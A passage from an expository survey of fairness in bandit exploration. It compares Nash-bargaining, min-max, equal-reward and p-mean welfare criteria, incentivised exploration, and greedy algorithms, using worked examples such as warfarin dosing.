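Baek and Farias prove that PF-UCB achieves the highest possible sum of log gains in the long run, for any arm averages. PF-UCB gives each inferior arm about as many trials as a regret-optimal algorithm would and changes only who receives them. Step 4 also sometimes picks a wrong arm, but the regret from those mistakes grows only as log log T.

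They also ran PF-UCB on the simulated problem described earlier, with averages of 0, 0.5 and 0.7. This time group B's regret kept growing, and group A's was lower than under KL-UCB. After 3,000 rounds, total regret was 4.7% higher than under KL-UCB. The long-run formulas predict an increase of about 10%, so the simulation had not yet reached the long run.

### How much total benefit is lost?

Baek and Farias define the price of fairness as the fraction of the total gain from pooling that the groups give up by using the Nash rule. In the two-group example, pooling can reduce total regret from 24 log T to 20 log T, but under the Nash rule it falls only to 21.6 log T. The groups give up 1.6 log T of a possible 4 log T reduction, so the price of fairness is 40%, although total regret is only 8% higher than the 20 log T they could have reached.

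For $G$ groups, they prove that

$$\text{price of fairness} \le 1 - r\,\frac{2\sqrt{G} - 1}{G}.$$

Each group's maximum gain is the most it could gain without leaving any other group worse off than that group would be alone. The ratio $r$ is the smallest of these maximum gains divided by the largest. If they are all equal, $r$ is 1, and the price is at most 9% for two groups, 25% for four and 81% for a hundred. In the example, $r$ is only 0.2 and the limit is 82%, which is too loose to be much use. A tighter limit of 50% applies when each arm is open either to every group or to just one, as in the example.

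The price of fairness was usually much lower in random problems. When Baek and Farias decided by coin flip which groups could use which arms, the median price was 7.3% with three groups and 1.5% with fifty. They also tested a setup in which one group could use every arm, including the best, and could do part of the exploring for each of the others. In that setup, the median price rose from 33% with three groups to 52% with fifty.

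### Sharing the cost of warfarin dosing

The Nash division also gave up little of the total gain from pooling in the warfarin study. Baek and Farias used their model of the patients to compare it with the regret-optimal policy. The table shows how much each group gains from pooling under each, as a multiple of log T.

| Patients | Gain under the regret-optimal policy | Gain under the Nash division |
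|---|---|---|
| First racial group | 23.7 | 25.6 |
| Second racial group | 69.2 | 49.4 |
| Third racial group | 7.6 | 24.6 |
| All, grouped by race | 100.4 | 99.6 |
| Under 70 | 13.1 | 15.4 |
| 70 and over | 54.9 | 48.7 |
| All, grouped by age | 68.0 | 64.1 |

The third racial group's gain more than triples, while the total falls by just 0.8%. Most of the burden moves to the second group, whose exploration cost rises from 5.6 to 25.4. The first group's cost falls to zero, even though it would have had the lowest cost if each group had learned alone.

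Grouping by age gives a smaller improvement and sacrifices more of the total gain, about 6%. Baek and Farias attribute this to the patient information their model uses to choose a dose, which includes age but not race. Patients of different races can therefore have identical profiles, so a result from one race can settle the choice of dose for another. Because profiles always differ between age groups, results from one group are less useful for choosing doses in another.

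Like the earlier warfarin figures, these come from solving equations with the fitted parameters, so they are a best case. A hospital would have to learn the right doses and the fair division at the same time, and its early estimates of both would be poor.

### Protecting the worst-off group

Blanchard and Goyal use a different idea of fairness, associated with the philosopher John Rawls. They try to make the highest regret of any group as low as possible, regardless of what each group's regret would have been alone. In the two-group example, this min-max rule moves trials from A to B until the two groups' regrets are equal.

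| Rule | Trials of arm 1 for B | A's regret | B's regret | Total regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate systems | 8 log T | 20 log T | 4 log T | 24 log T |
| Lowest total regret | 0 | 20 log T | 0 | 20 log T |
| Nash bargain | 4 log T | 19.6 log T | 2 log T | 21.6 log T |
| Lowest regret for the worst-off group | 33.3 log T | 16.7 log T | 16.7 log T | 33.3 log T |

Group B now has four times the regret it would have alone, so B would do better to leave. Total regret is also higher than if the groups had never pooled their results. The Nash rule can't produce either outcome, because it requires every group to gain.

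Blanchard and Goyal's algorithm, Col-UCB, begins by giving every arm a fixed minimum number of trials. It then keeps a confidence interval for each arm. An arm is in contention for a group if the group has at least two arms that could still be its best and this is one of them. In each round, the algorithm chooses the probability $x_{g,a}$ that group $g$ tries arm $a$, for every arm in contention, by solving a linear program:

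$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{maximise } q \text{ subject to}\quad & \sum_a \hat\Delta_{g,a}\, x_{g,a} \le \varepsilon && \text{for every group } g,\\
& \sum_a x_{g,a} \le 1 && \text{for every group } g,\\
& \sum_g x_{g,a} \ge q && \text{for every arm } a \text{ in contention.}
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $\hat\Delta_{g,a}$ is the estimated gap between arm $a$ and the group's best arm. Every arm in contention gets at least $q$ trials per round on average, so maximising $q$ settles which arms are best as quickly as possible. With the remaining probability, the group gets the arm that looks best for it.

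The first constraint limits how much any group can expect to lose in one round. The limit is

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{C \log T}{P}},$$

where $C$ is a constant and $P$ is the number of trials so far of the least-tried arm in contention. This is roughly the smallest gap that the data can reveal at that point. A group that is still undecided between two arms may be losing about this much per round anyway. Other groups can therefore lose up to $\varepsilon$ to help it without much increasing the highest regret. As the evidence accumulates, $\varepsilon$ shrinks and they do less.

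Suppose that in the two-group example $\varepsilon$ has fallen to 0.1 and the estimated gaps are accurate. B's best arm is already clear, but A's could still be either arm 1 or arm 2. Solving the program gives B arm 1 in 20% of rounds, the most the limit allows, because 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. A gets arm 1 in 40% of rounds and arm 2 in 60%. A therefore loses 0.04 per round and B loses 0.1, so at this stage B loses more than A, the group it is helping.

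That is consistent with Blanchard and Goyal's guarantee, which concerns only the order of magnitude of the highest regret. For any given pattern of access to arms, Col-UCB's highest regret on its hardest problem is at most on the order of $\log^2 T$ times the best that any algorithm could guarantee. For a million rounds, $\log^2 T$ is about 190. Blanchard and Goyal prove a similar result for each individual problem. The constants are also large. With three arms and a million rounds, the formula requires about 14,000 trials of each arm before the algorithm uses the linear program. They say they did not try to optimise these constants, and a practical version would need smaller ones.

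The analysis also shows when sharing arms helps. Suppose a group has two arms whose averages differ by $1/\sqrt{T}$. Telling them apart takes on the order of $T$ trials, and if the group explores alone, its regret would be on the order of $\sqrt{T}$. Another group that can use these arms but has a much better one elsewhere loses a lot each time it tries them. It can do only about $\sqrt{T}$ trials before its own regret is just as high. It would therefore take about $\sqrt{T}$ such groups to substantially reduce the first group's regret, or 1,000 groups over a million rounds.

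The general result has the same threshold, with $N$ at least on the order of $\sqrt{T}$. If the number of groups able to use any set of arms is at least $N$ times the number of arms in the set, then the worst-off group's regret is on the order of $T^{2/3}/N^{1/3}$. Multiplying $N$ by eight therefore halves that regret. Far fewer groups are enough when the arms in question are close to the best for all of them, because then no group loses much by helping to explore.

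### Equal rewards

An earlier approach compares the groups' rewards instead of their regret. In *Achieving User-Side Fairness in Contextual Bandits*, Huang, Labille and colleagues (2020) aim to give two groups the same average reward. Their example is a system that recommends educational videos, where the reward is how much a student's performance improves.

The Fair-LinUCB algorithm tracks each group's average reward, both overall and for each arm. It then adjusts LinUCB's score for each arm, favouring arms that have worked better for the group that is behind. The adjustment doesn't depend on which user arrives, so it can close the gap both by giving better videos to the group that is behind and by giving less suitable videos to the group that is ahead.

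Huang and colleagues tested Fair-LinUCB on simulated students built from census records, with a pool of 100 videos. They assumed that students learn more from speakers of their own sex. With 30 male and 70 female speakers, LinUCB gave male students an average reward of 0.802 and female students 0.839, while Fair-LinUCB gave both 0.819. With equal numbers of male and female speakers, LinUCB gave men 0.824 and women 0.812, while Fair-LinUCB gave both 0.709, leaving both groups worse off than under LinUCB. Huang and colleagues note that a different weight on fairness might have worked better there. In their main test, a slightly lower weight left a gap of 0.004 between the groups and brought rewards closer to the best possible than LinUCB did.

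Equal rewards are a poor goal when the groups have different options. In the two-group example, A's best arm averages 0.5 and B's averages 0.9. The only way to equalise their rewards is to give arm 1 permanently to 80% of group B. Over a million rounds, A would gain nothing and B would lose about 200,000 in reward, compared with a total regret of about 300 under the Nash rule.

Fair-LinUCB wouldn't go that far, because its adjustment shrinks as the confidence intervals narrow. This lets Huang and colleagues prove that its regret is of the same order as LinUCB's, but it also means the algorithm can't keep rewards equal in the long run if the groups' best arms differ in value. Baek and Farias regard unequal access to good arms as a separate problem, since it would remain even if the system knew every arm's average reward and didn't need to explore.

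Later work compares each person with a hypothetical counterpart, such as the same student but of the other sex. *Minimax Optimal Regret for Causal Logistic Bandits with Counterfactual Fairness* (2026) requires their expected rewards to differ by no more than a set tolerance. Nobody can observe the counterpart's reward, so the algorithm estimates it using a causal model supplied in advance. It explores for a period before it starts to exploit, partly to make that estimate, so checking for this kind of fairness can require more exploration.

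### Who counts as a group?

All the methods that divide exploration between groups require group labels, and the result can depend heavily on how the designer defines the groups. Suppose the designer of the two-group example splits A into men and women, who can use the same arms as before. Alone, each half would need 200 log T trials of arm 1. Together they need only 100 log T each, so pooling with the other half already reduces each half's regret by 10 log T. Under the Nash rule, B then no longer has to explore. Changing only the labels has cut B's regret from 2 log T to zero and brought the total regret of A's members back up from 19.6 log T to 20 log T.

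This happens because the rule gives every group equal weight, so a group of a hundred people affects the sum of log gains as much as a group of a million. A designer could spare one set of people by defining the groups in a particular way, so the choice of groups needs as much scrutiny as the choice of rule.

A company may also be unable to use the relevant labels. Rombach, Liberali and Li (2025), in *Ethical Bandits*, point out that EU data protection law prohibits, in principle, using sensitive data such as ethnic origin. They simulated several bandit algorithms that choose which news article to feature, using click rates from a randomised experiment on Yahoo's front page in 2009. They divided readers into three groups, with 71% in the majority and 12% in the minority.

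Each group's score measures how well the algorithm served it, with about 1 being the best possible. With access to the labels, the algorithm scored nearly 1 for every group. Without them, it learned to feature what the majority liked, and scored 0.98 for the majority and 0.46 for the minority. These scores come from the last tenth of the simulation, so they mostly reflect what the algorithm had settled on rather than the harm from exploring.

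To get around the restriction, Rombach and colleagues propose that a separate office inside the company hold the labels and calculate the probability of featuring each article. The recommendation system receives only these probabilities, which are the same for every reader. The researchers tried three rules for setting them.

| Method | Majority | Intermediate group | Minority | Average per reader |
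|---|---|---|---|---|
| No access to labels | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.46 | 0.92 |
| Maximise the sum of group scores | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.78 |
| Maximise the lowest group's score | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Maximise a product of group scores | 0.70 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.78 |

The product rule is a version of the Nash bargain. Like the rule that maximises the sum, it serves the minority better than the majority. It also raises the sum of the three groups' scores from 2.43 to 2.66, but this sum gives each group equal weight. Weighted by the number of readers in each group, the average score falls from 0.92 to 0.78. The company could avoid most of this loss by showing different articles to different groups, but that would require the labels.

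### Comparing one group's losses with another's

The min-max rule makes sense only if a unit of regret means the same thing for every group. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (Han, Banerjee and Sun, 2026) shows what can go wrong otherwise. The paper is about prediction, not exploration, but it compares the same bargaining rules. In one test, age was used to predict the incomes of workers in North Dakota, and it was about ten times as useful for non-white workers as for white workers. Minimising the larger of the two groups' regrets gave non-white workers 82% of the improvement possible for them, but it made predictions for white workers worse than guessing the average, by 74% of the improvement possible for them.

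Han and colleagues prefer the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, which gives each group the same fraction of its possible improvement. In this test, both groups got 57%. The rule replaces Nash's axiom about irrelevant alternatives with monotonicity. Under the Nash rule, new options can leave a group worse off even if they don't raise the best result any other group could achieve. Monotonicity rules this out. Baek and Farias say that PF-UCB could be adapted to other rules such as this one by changing the formula it maximises, but that someone would have to prove that the new version works.

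The Nash rule does not compare groups, because its invariance axiom makes the units irrelevant. This is useful when nobody knows how to compare the groups' benefits, but a weakness when people do know. Suppose a bad outcome is ten times as serious for group B, who might be frail patients, as for group A. The Nash rule still gives B 4 log T trials. Measured in A's units, B loses 20 log T so that A can save 0.4 log T. The min-max rule responds to the difference by reducing B's trials from 33 log T to about 4 log T.

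### Exposing one group to spare another

Even when both groups' losses are equally serious, the Nash rule by design gives some people a worse option than necessary. Over a million rounds of the two-group example, about 55 members of group B receive arm 1, only so that members of group A don't have to. Those 55 people lose about 28 in total, while group A loses about 5.5 less than it otherwise would. Their trials aren't needed to find B's best arm, since 8 log T results would be enough and A's trials alone provide 196 log T.

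If the arms are advertisements or news stories, this is probably acceptable. In medicine it is hard to defend, because the doctor would already have strong evidence that the treatment is worse for that patient. The case for the Nash rule is stronger in the warfarin study, where it moves a large burden off the third racial group and increases total regret by only about 1%. But under the rule, more patients in the second group get the wrong dose.

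In *Learning to Be Fair*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2021) object to starting from axioms, because the axioms may conflict with what policymakers want. They propose that the people responsible first say how much they value different outcomes, including equality between groups. An algorithm then looks for the policy that scores best by those values.

Chohlas-Wood and colleagues give the example of a public defender's office in Santa Clara County, California, that offers clients rides to court. If the office had a budget of $80,000 and chose the policy that prevents the most missed court dates, it would spend an average of $7.40 per white client and $5.38 per Vietnamese client, because Vietnamese clients tend to live farther from the courthouse. The office could decide how many extra missed dates it would accept to reduce that difference. The researchers then use bandit methods to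 learn the best policy. In simulations based on the office's records, participants did better during the learning period than they would have in a randomised trial.

A hospital could use the same approach to decide how many extra patients it would be willing to harm to share the burden of exploration more evenly. Choosing this number would be uncomfortable, but the Nash rule also implies a number, possibly one that nobody at the hospital would choose. In the two-group example, the rule allows five units of harm to B for every unit it spares A.

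The evidence for all these methods comes from proofs, simulations and calculations on past data, and none of the papers reports a test on live users. A live test would be most useful for studying the early rounds, when PF-UCB sets each group's share from poor estimates and the long-run theorems guarantee little. It could also show which members of each group receive the trials, since a division that is fair between groups can still put most of the burden on the people who arrive first.

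## Can the first users be protected from paying for later ones?

Ordinary regret is a total over everyone the system serves, so good results for later users can hide bad treatment of the first ones. Suppose a hospital gives its first 1,000 patients a useless drug and the next 999,000 the best one, which works for 90% of patients. The average regret is only 0.0009 per patient. If the hospital then gives the best drug to another million patients, the average halves, although nothing has changed for the first 1,000.

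Since 2022, several papers on bandits have tried to correct this unfairness by treating each round as a different person and giving more weight to the people with the lowest expected rewards.

### Giving more weight to low rewards

Write $m_t$ for the ex-ante reward of the $t$-th person. It is an average over the algorithm's random choices and also over the results that earlier people might have had. For any number $p$ up to 1, the $p$-mean of these rewards is

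$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} m_t^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}.$$

When $p$ is 1, $M_p$ is the ordinary average. As $p$ approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, the $T$-th root of the product of all the rewards, which economists call Nash social welfare. As $p$ falls towards minus infinity, it approaches the reward of the worst-off person. The $p$-mean regret is the best arm's average reward minus $M_p$.

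Suppose 10 people can each expect a reward of 0.1 and another 90 can each expect 0.9, which is the most any arm offers.

| $p$ | Type of mean | Value | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Average | 0.82 | 0.08 |
| 0 | Geometric (Nash) | 0.72 | 0.18 |
| −1 | Harmonic | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| −2 | | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Minus infinity | Worst-off person | 0.10 | 0.80 |

If all 100 people could expect 0.82, every row would show 0.82. The harmonic mean is so low because it adds up the inverses of the rewards, and the 10 people at 0.1 contribute as much to that sum as the 90 people at 0.9.

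The Nash bargain between groups also maximises a product, but the product is of each group's gain over what it would have had alone. Here the product is of the rewards themselves, so the result depends on what the designer counts as zero. In the clinic with harm rates of 2% and 10%, suppose 1,000 of 10,000 patients are certain to get the worse treatment. If the reward is the chance of avoiding harm, 0.98 or 0.90, the average is 0.9720 and the harmonic mean is 0.9714, so the choice of $p$ hardly matters, although those 1,000 patients face five times the risk of harm. If the designer instead scores the safer treatment as 1 and the worse one as 0, the patients' risks stay the same, but the average is 0.9 and the geometric mean is zero.

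### Nash regret

*Fairness and Welfare Quantification for Regret in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Barman, Khan and colleagues, 2022) introduced Nash regret, which is $p$-mean regret with $p$ = 0. Its main example is a clinical trial, where the average can look good even if doctors test drugs carelessly on the first patients. Nash regret is never lower than average regret.

They show that the textbook UCB rule can have almost the worst possible Nash regret. In their example, one treatment always works and the other almost never does. With a million people, UCB gives the useless treatment to about 28 of them, so its average regret is tiny. But UCB doesn't choose at random, and the useless treatment fails almost every time, so anyone who knew the two success rates could work out in advance which places in the queue would get it. The people in those places have an ex-ante reward of almost zero, and a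 few such values pull the geometric mean close to zero.

Tossing a coin for each of the first 60 people or so would largely solve the problem. About 30 people would still get the useless treatment, but each of the 60 would have had an even chance of the good one. Barman and colleagues propose an algorithm that works on this principle. It first chooses arms uniformly at random for a fixed number of rounds, then switches to a version of UCB that allows a smaller margin of uncertainty for arms with low averages. They prove that with $k$ arms its Nash regret is at most of order $\sqrt{k \log k \log T / T}$, which is the best possible, apart from logarithmic factors, even for average regret.

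However, the random phase is very long, about 101,000 rounds by their formula for two arms and a million people. Sarkar, Pandey and Ray Chowdhury (2025), in *Revisiting Social Welfare in Bandits*, made its length depend on the results. Their algorithm, Welfarist-UCB, gives out the arms in random order until one has had enough trials and its average reward is clearly above zero, and then runs almost standard UCB. It achieves nearly the best possible regret for every $p$ from 0 to 1. It also allows some negative rewards, as long as no arm's average reward is negative.

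Applying the three algorithms' formulas to the example with a million people gives these approximate results.

| Algorithm | People given the useless treatment | Lowest ex-ante reward | Average reward | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCB | 28 | Almost 0 | 0.99997 | Almost 0 |
| Barman and colleagues' algorithm | 50,500 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Welfarist-UCB | 960 | 0.5 | 0.999 | 0.999 |

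By the geometric mean, UCB is by far the worst of the three, although it gives the fewest people the useless treatment. The example is extreme, and the constants in the other two algorithms are larger than a practical version would need. Still, the example shows that low Nash regret doesn't mean that few people are harmed. Low Nash regret mainly rules out systems that give some people almost no chance of a good option.

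### Stricter protection costs more when there are many arms

Negative values of $p$ protect the worst-off more strongly. For these, Sarkar, Dutta and Ray Chowdhury (2026), in *Price of Fairness in Bandits*, established how regret must grow with the number of arms. Write $q$ for $-p$, so that a larger $q$ means stricter fairness, and $\sigma$ for the amount of noise in the rewards. They prove that on its hardest problem, every algorithm has regret of at least the order of

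$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{k^{\max(1,\,q)}}{T}}.$$

Up to $q$ = 1, this expression is the same as for ordinary average regret. Above that, each extra arm increases it by more. With 100 arms and $\sigma$ = 1, and ignoring constants, reducing it to 0.1 takes 10,000 people at $q$ = 1, a million at $q$ = 2 and 100 million at $q$ = 3.

The proof uses a problem in which one arm has an average reward of $\mu$ and the others average zero. At the start nobody knows which arm is good, so the first person gets it with probability about $1/k$ and has an ex-ante reward of about $\mu/k$. Raising that reward to the power $-q$ adds a penalty proportional to $k^q$.

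The system can't leave this stage quickly. The expected information from one round is at most the chance of choosing the good arm multiplied by $\mu^2/2\sigma^2$. Doubling that chance from $1/k$ to $2/k$ requires an amount of information of the order of $1/k$, so it takes on the order of $\sigma^2/\mu^2$ rounds, however many arms there are. More arms don't make this first stage longer, but they make everyone in it worse off. The total penalty is of the order of $k^q\sigma^2/\mu^2$, and averaging it over $T$ people gives a regret of about

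$$\mu \cdot \frac{k^q\sigma^2}{\mu^2 T} = \frac{\sigma^2 k^q}{\mu T},$$

as long as this is less than $\mu$, the most anyone can lose. The regret is highest when the two are equal, at $\mu = \sigma\sqrt{k^q/T}$, and this gives the bound for $q$ above 1.

For negative $p$, the guarantee for Welfarist-UCB was on the order of $k^{(q+1)/2}/\sqrt{T}$. With 100 arms and $q$ above 1, that is ten times the new lower bound. This is because Welfarist-UCB tries all the arms equally often at first, so each user in that phase has only a $1/k$ chance of getting the best one.

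### Pairing a risky trial with a good arm

Sarkar and colleagues remove the extra factor with an algorithm called UCB-HARE, short for "Harmonic Anchored Rank Exploration". It starts by putting the arms in a random order and then serves people in pairs:

1. It looks up the next arm to explore in a fixed schedule. The first arm in the order comes up most often, the second half as often, the third a third as often, and so on.
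2. It tosses a coin to decide which person in the pair gets that arm.
3. It gives the other person the anchor, which is the arm with the highest lower confidence bound, provided that this bound is above zero. If no arm qualifies yet, both people get the scheduled arm.
4. After each pair, it checks whether there is an anchor and whether every arm has had at least $32\sigma^2 \log(8kT/\delta)/B^2$ trials, where $B$ is the anchor's lower bound and $\delta$ is a small allowed probability of error. Once both conditions hold, it switches to standard UCB.

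Because of the uneven schedule, the arms early in the order soon have enough trials for a reliable estimate. Once the first $a$ arms do, there is an $a/k$ chance that the best arm is among them. If it is, the anchor's average is very likely to be at least three quarters of the best arm's. The coin toss gives each person in the pair an even chance of getting the anchor. Sarkar and colleagues prove that everyone's ex-ante reward is therefore at least $a/(4k)$ times the best arm's average, so this minimum rises steadily during the exploration phase. Under uniform exploration, the minimum stays near $1/k$ of the best arm's average until the phase ends. UCB-HARE's regret matches the lower bound except for logarithmic factors.

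They tested UCB-HARE on simulated problems with 50 arms and up to a million rounds, with $p$ set to −0.5, −2 and −20. In all three cases, its regret fell faster than that of Welfarist-UCB and an older algorithm. In another simulation, 195 of 200 arms had an average reward of 10, and the other five had averages from 200 to 1,000. Welfarist-UCB's ex-ante reward stayed at about 25 for the whole first phase, while UCB-HARE's rose in steps as it found better anchors. That result comes from a single run, which they describe as representative. In a further test, the two algorithms performed about equally well at $q$ = 1, and neither made much progress for a long time at $q$ = 10 and 20.

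These problems are much easier than most medical ones. In the 50-arm test, the averages ranged from 10 to 1,000 and the noise had a standard deviation of only 20, so a few trials were often enough to tell two arms apart. Drugs usually differ by much less than the variation between patients. Also, an anchor only has to be better than zero. At the clinic, where a reward of 1 means no harm, the treatment that harms 10% of patients would easily qualify.

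### What the guarantees leave out

All of these results assume that no arm has a negative average reward. Sarkar and colleagues defend this by saying that in applications such as clinical trials, someone has already screened the arms for safety. Individual patients may still suffer side effects, but no treatment does more harm than good on average. The assumption is also mathematically necessary, since a geometric mean makes no sense with negative numbers. An operator who can't rule out harmful arms beforehand therefore needs a different method, one that limits harm in every round.

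High rewards for later users can also hide early losses. Suppose that, out of a million users, the first 100 can expect a reward of 0.1 and the rest can expect 0.9. The Nash regret is only about 0.0002, because those 100 are such a small share of the total. The minimum, at $p$ = minus infinity, avoids this problem, but no algorithm can bring that kind of regret to zero, since the system has to serve the first person before it has learned anything.

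The guarantees also cover only ex-ante fairness, which concerns the reward each person can expect, and not ex-post fairness, which concerns what people actually get. Suppose a coin toss gives each of 200 people an arm worth either 0.1 or 0.9. Everyone's expected reward is 0.5, so the geometric mean of the expected rewards is also 0.5. After the tosses, about 100 people have each arm, and the geometric mean of what they got is about 0.3.

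*Nash Social Welfare for Multi Armed Bandits* (Ghosh, 2026) argues that the second figure is the one that matters in a clinical trial, because nobody can repeat the sequence of treatments given to patients. Ghosh therefore calculates the geometric mean from the average rewards of the arms that people receive. The algorithm keeps this stricter regret to the order of $\sqrt{k/T}$, apart from logarithmic factors, with high probability on the actual run. This works only if every arm has an average reward above zero, because the geometric mean falls to zero if even one person receives an arm with an average of zero.

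Barman and colleagues had considered the same measure but preferred the ex-ante one because they wanted to assess what each person could expect. They also rejected a version based on actual outcomes as unreasonable, since a single failure makes the geometric mean zero even if every patient gets the best available drug.

A lottery protects people who would otherwise be certain to get the worse option, and it prevents an operator from giving that option to the people least likely to complain. But it doesn't help those who lose. It is also hard to hold a fair lottery across time. A hospital can draw lots among today's patients, but it can't include the patients of ten years from now, who will benefit most from what it learns.

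### When users can refuse

In the cases so far, the system decides which arm each person gets, but navigation apps, review sites and shops can only recommend one. Slivkins points out in *Exploration and Persuasion* (2024) that users who care only about their own result tend to choose the arm that currently looks best, so one that looks slightly worse at the start may never be tried.

In 2014, Ilan Kremer, Yishay Mansour and Motty Perry proposed a way to persuade users to explore without paying them. The method, called incentivised exploration, relies on the recommender knowing more than any user does. The recommender withholds the results and gives each person only a recommendation, chosen so that following it is in that person's interest given what they know.

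*On Incentivized Exploration beyond Bayesianism and Full-Information* (Chakarov, Cohen and Srebro, 2026) gives an example with two arms, where each arm's reward is the same for everyone. Arm 1's reward is equally likely to be any amount between 0 and 1. Arm 2 has a 40% chance of giving 1 and otherwise gives 0. The first person chooses arm 1 because it gives 0.5 on average, while arm 2 gives 0.4. If the result is public and above 0.4, nobody will ever try arm 2.

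Suppose instead that the recommender keeps the result private and announces that it will recommend arm 2 to the second person if arm 1 turned out to be worth 0.8 or less. A second person who gets that recommendation knows only that arm 1 is worth between 0 and 0.8, or 0.4 on average. Arm 2 is also worth 0.4 on average, so the second person has no reason to refuse.

The third person gets a recommendation for arm 2 in two cases. Either the second person tried it and it was worth 1 (32% probability), or nobody has tried it yet because arm 1 was worth more than 0.8 (20% probability). The third person can't tell which case applies, but averaged over both, arm 2 is worth 0.77 and arm 1 is worth 0.59, so it makes sense to follow the recommendation. After three people, the recommender knows what both arms are worth.

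Mansour, Slivkins and Syrgkanis (2015), in *Bayesian Incentive-Compatible Bandit Exploration*, extended this idea to noisy rewards and any fixed number of arms. Their algorithm hides one round of exploration among many rounds of exploitation. Each recommendation is then much more likely to be based on good results than to be an experiment, so users have a reason to follow it. In the long run, regret grows no faster than it would if the system could give orders. But the algorithm incurs extra regret at the start, which depends on how reluctant people are to try the unfamiliar arms. This extra regret can be arbitrarily large, and in some cases it grows exponentially with the number of arms.

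*Geometry Meets Incentives* (2025) describes a similar pattern for a version of the problem that includes information about users. After a fixed amount of initial exploration, users have good reason to follow Thompson sampling's recommendations without further persuasion. Persuading people to explore is therefore difficult mainly with the early users.

The method also depends on users not finding out the results elsewhere. Chakarov and colleagues consider a case where each user has a 50% chance of privately seeing all earlier results. If arm 1 was worth more than 0.4, a user who knows this will refuse to try arm 2. The recommender can't tell which users know, so it can't make a recommendation for arm 2 that every user would want to follow. More general messages can still work in this example, but not in every case. This is a serious limit in practice, because drivers listen to traffic reports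 and diners talk to their friends.

### Withholding results or paying people

The alternative is to publish the results and pay someone to explore. In the example, if arm 1 turns out to be worth 0.7, a payment of 0.3 is enough to persuade the second person to try arm 2. The table compares what each person can expect under each approach, before anyone knows what the arms are worth.

| | Results published, no payment | Results withheld | Results published, second person paid |
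|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Second person | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.58, including the payment |
| Third person | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Everyone after that | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Mansour and colleagues regard their method as fair because it never lowers anyone's expected reward. That is true compared with ignoring the recommender, which would give the second person an expected reward of 0.50. But the recommender already has information that would raise this to 0.58, and withholds it. The second and third people therefore still give up expected reward for the benefit of later users.

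Whether this is acceptable depends partly on what users know. In theory, they know the recommender's rule and that some recommendations are experiments, so the recommender doesn't have to deceive them. Mansour and colleagues also assume that users calculate probabilities correctly, don't mind risk and trust the recommender to follow its rule. Few users of a navigation app could check any of this. If the operator doesn't disclose its experiments, users follow the app's advice because they wrongly believe it is always the best available.

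Medical researchers also withhold results while a trial is running. Mansour and colleagues say that, as far as they know, the rules on informed consent don't require researchers to reveal these results, and that revealing them could bias patients and doctors towards the treatment that seems to be ahead. However, trial patients have agreed to take part in research, unlike someone who asks an app for directions.

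Paying the people who take the risk shifts the cost to the operator. In this example, the average payment is 0.18 and each later person gains about 0.07, so the total gain exceeds the payment after three more people. For a slow route or a disappointing meal, paying seems fairer than withholding the results, because the person who takes the risk is compensated.

Paying people to accept the risk is harder to defend in medicine. Mansour and colleagues point out that money doesn't fully make up for a bad outcome in a trial, and that payment may appeal more to poorer patients. The results would then be less representative, and the people who most need the money would take most of the risk.

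## Would it be fairer not to explore at all?

An operator could avoid most of the objections to exploration by using a greedy algorithm, which gives each user the option that looks best for them on present evidence. Nobody would take a risk for the sake of later users, so there would be no burden to divide between groups. The operator also wouldn't need to withhold results or pay people to experiment. Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017), in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, add that it may be unethical for a doctor to choose a treatment other than the one that seems best for the patient. Raghavan and colleagues point out that a greedy system is also typically cheaper to design and deploy.

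But a greedy algorithm can abandon the better option for good because of one unlucky first patient, as in the clinic with two treatments.

### How a greedy algorithm gets stuck

Trying each option on more patients at the start makes such a mistake less likely but doesn't rule it out. Suppose drug A cures 60% of patients and drug B cures 50%. A hospital gives each drug to ten patients, then always uses the one with the higher cure rate so far. After those 20 patients, the worse drug is ahead about a quarter of the time.

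Suppose A has cured four of its ten patients and B has cured six. If B then cures exactly half of the later patients, the record changes as follows.

| Patients treated so far | A's observed cure rate | B's observed cure rate | Next patient gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40% | 60% | B |
| 40 | 40% | 53% | B |
| 120 | 40% | 51% | B |
| 1,020 | 40% | 50% | B |

The hospital's estimate for B becomes very accurate, but its estimate for A never changes. It will return to A only if a run of bad luck takes its estimate for B below 40%, and the chance that this ever happens is about 15%. Otherwise, about 100 extra patients in every 1,000 remain uncured.

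*Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) shows when this can happen if the system knows in advance how the arms' rewards are related. Greedy is safe only if, for every inferior arm, knowing that arm's true average would prove that it isn't the best. For example, if the hospital knew that the two cure rates add up to 110%, learning that B cures 50% would reveal that A cures 60%. Without such knowledge, B's results are consistent with A being worse, and the algorithm has some chance of using B forever.

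That kind of knowledge is rare. Slivkins and colleagues find that greedy fails on almost all problems in several widely studied classes, including those where an arm's reward is a linear function of its features. They count it as a failure if greedy, starting with a single result for each arm, has any chance of getting stuck, even a very small one. When the system also sees facts about each person, greedy can succeed or fail.

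### When varied patients do the exploring

Differences between people can give a greedy algorithm evidence it would otherwise lack. Suppose drug A lowers every patient's blood pressure by 10 points. Drug B lowers it by 5 points at age 30 and by one more point for every five years after that, so B is better for patients over 55. Early bad luck makes B look 3 points less effective than it is, so the algorithm gives B only to patients over 70. Those patients do better than it predicted, so it raises its estimate for B and gives the drug to younger patients until the cut-off reaches 55.

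Nobody in this example received a drug that looked worse for them. But if the hospital had no patients over 70, it would never have used B, and patients between 55 and 70 would have kept getting the worse drug. If the early error had been larger, so that B looked 10 points less effective than it was, the cut-off would have been 105, and even a hospital with many elderly patients would have learned nothing.

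Bastani and colleagues therefore use a condition that has to hold however wrong the current estimates are. Write $X$ for the list of a person's features, and assume that each arm's expected reward is a weighted sum of them. The condition, called covariate diversity, requires a fixed number $\lambda_0 > 0$ such that, for every vector $u$,

$$\lambda_{\min}\left(\mathbb{E}\left[XX^\top \mathbf{1}\{X^\top u \ge 0\}\right]\right) \ge \lambda_0.$$

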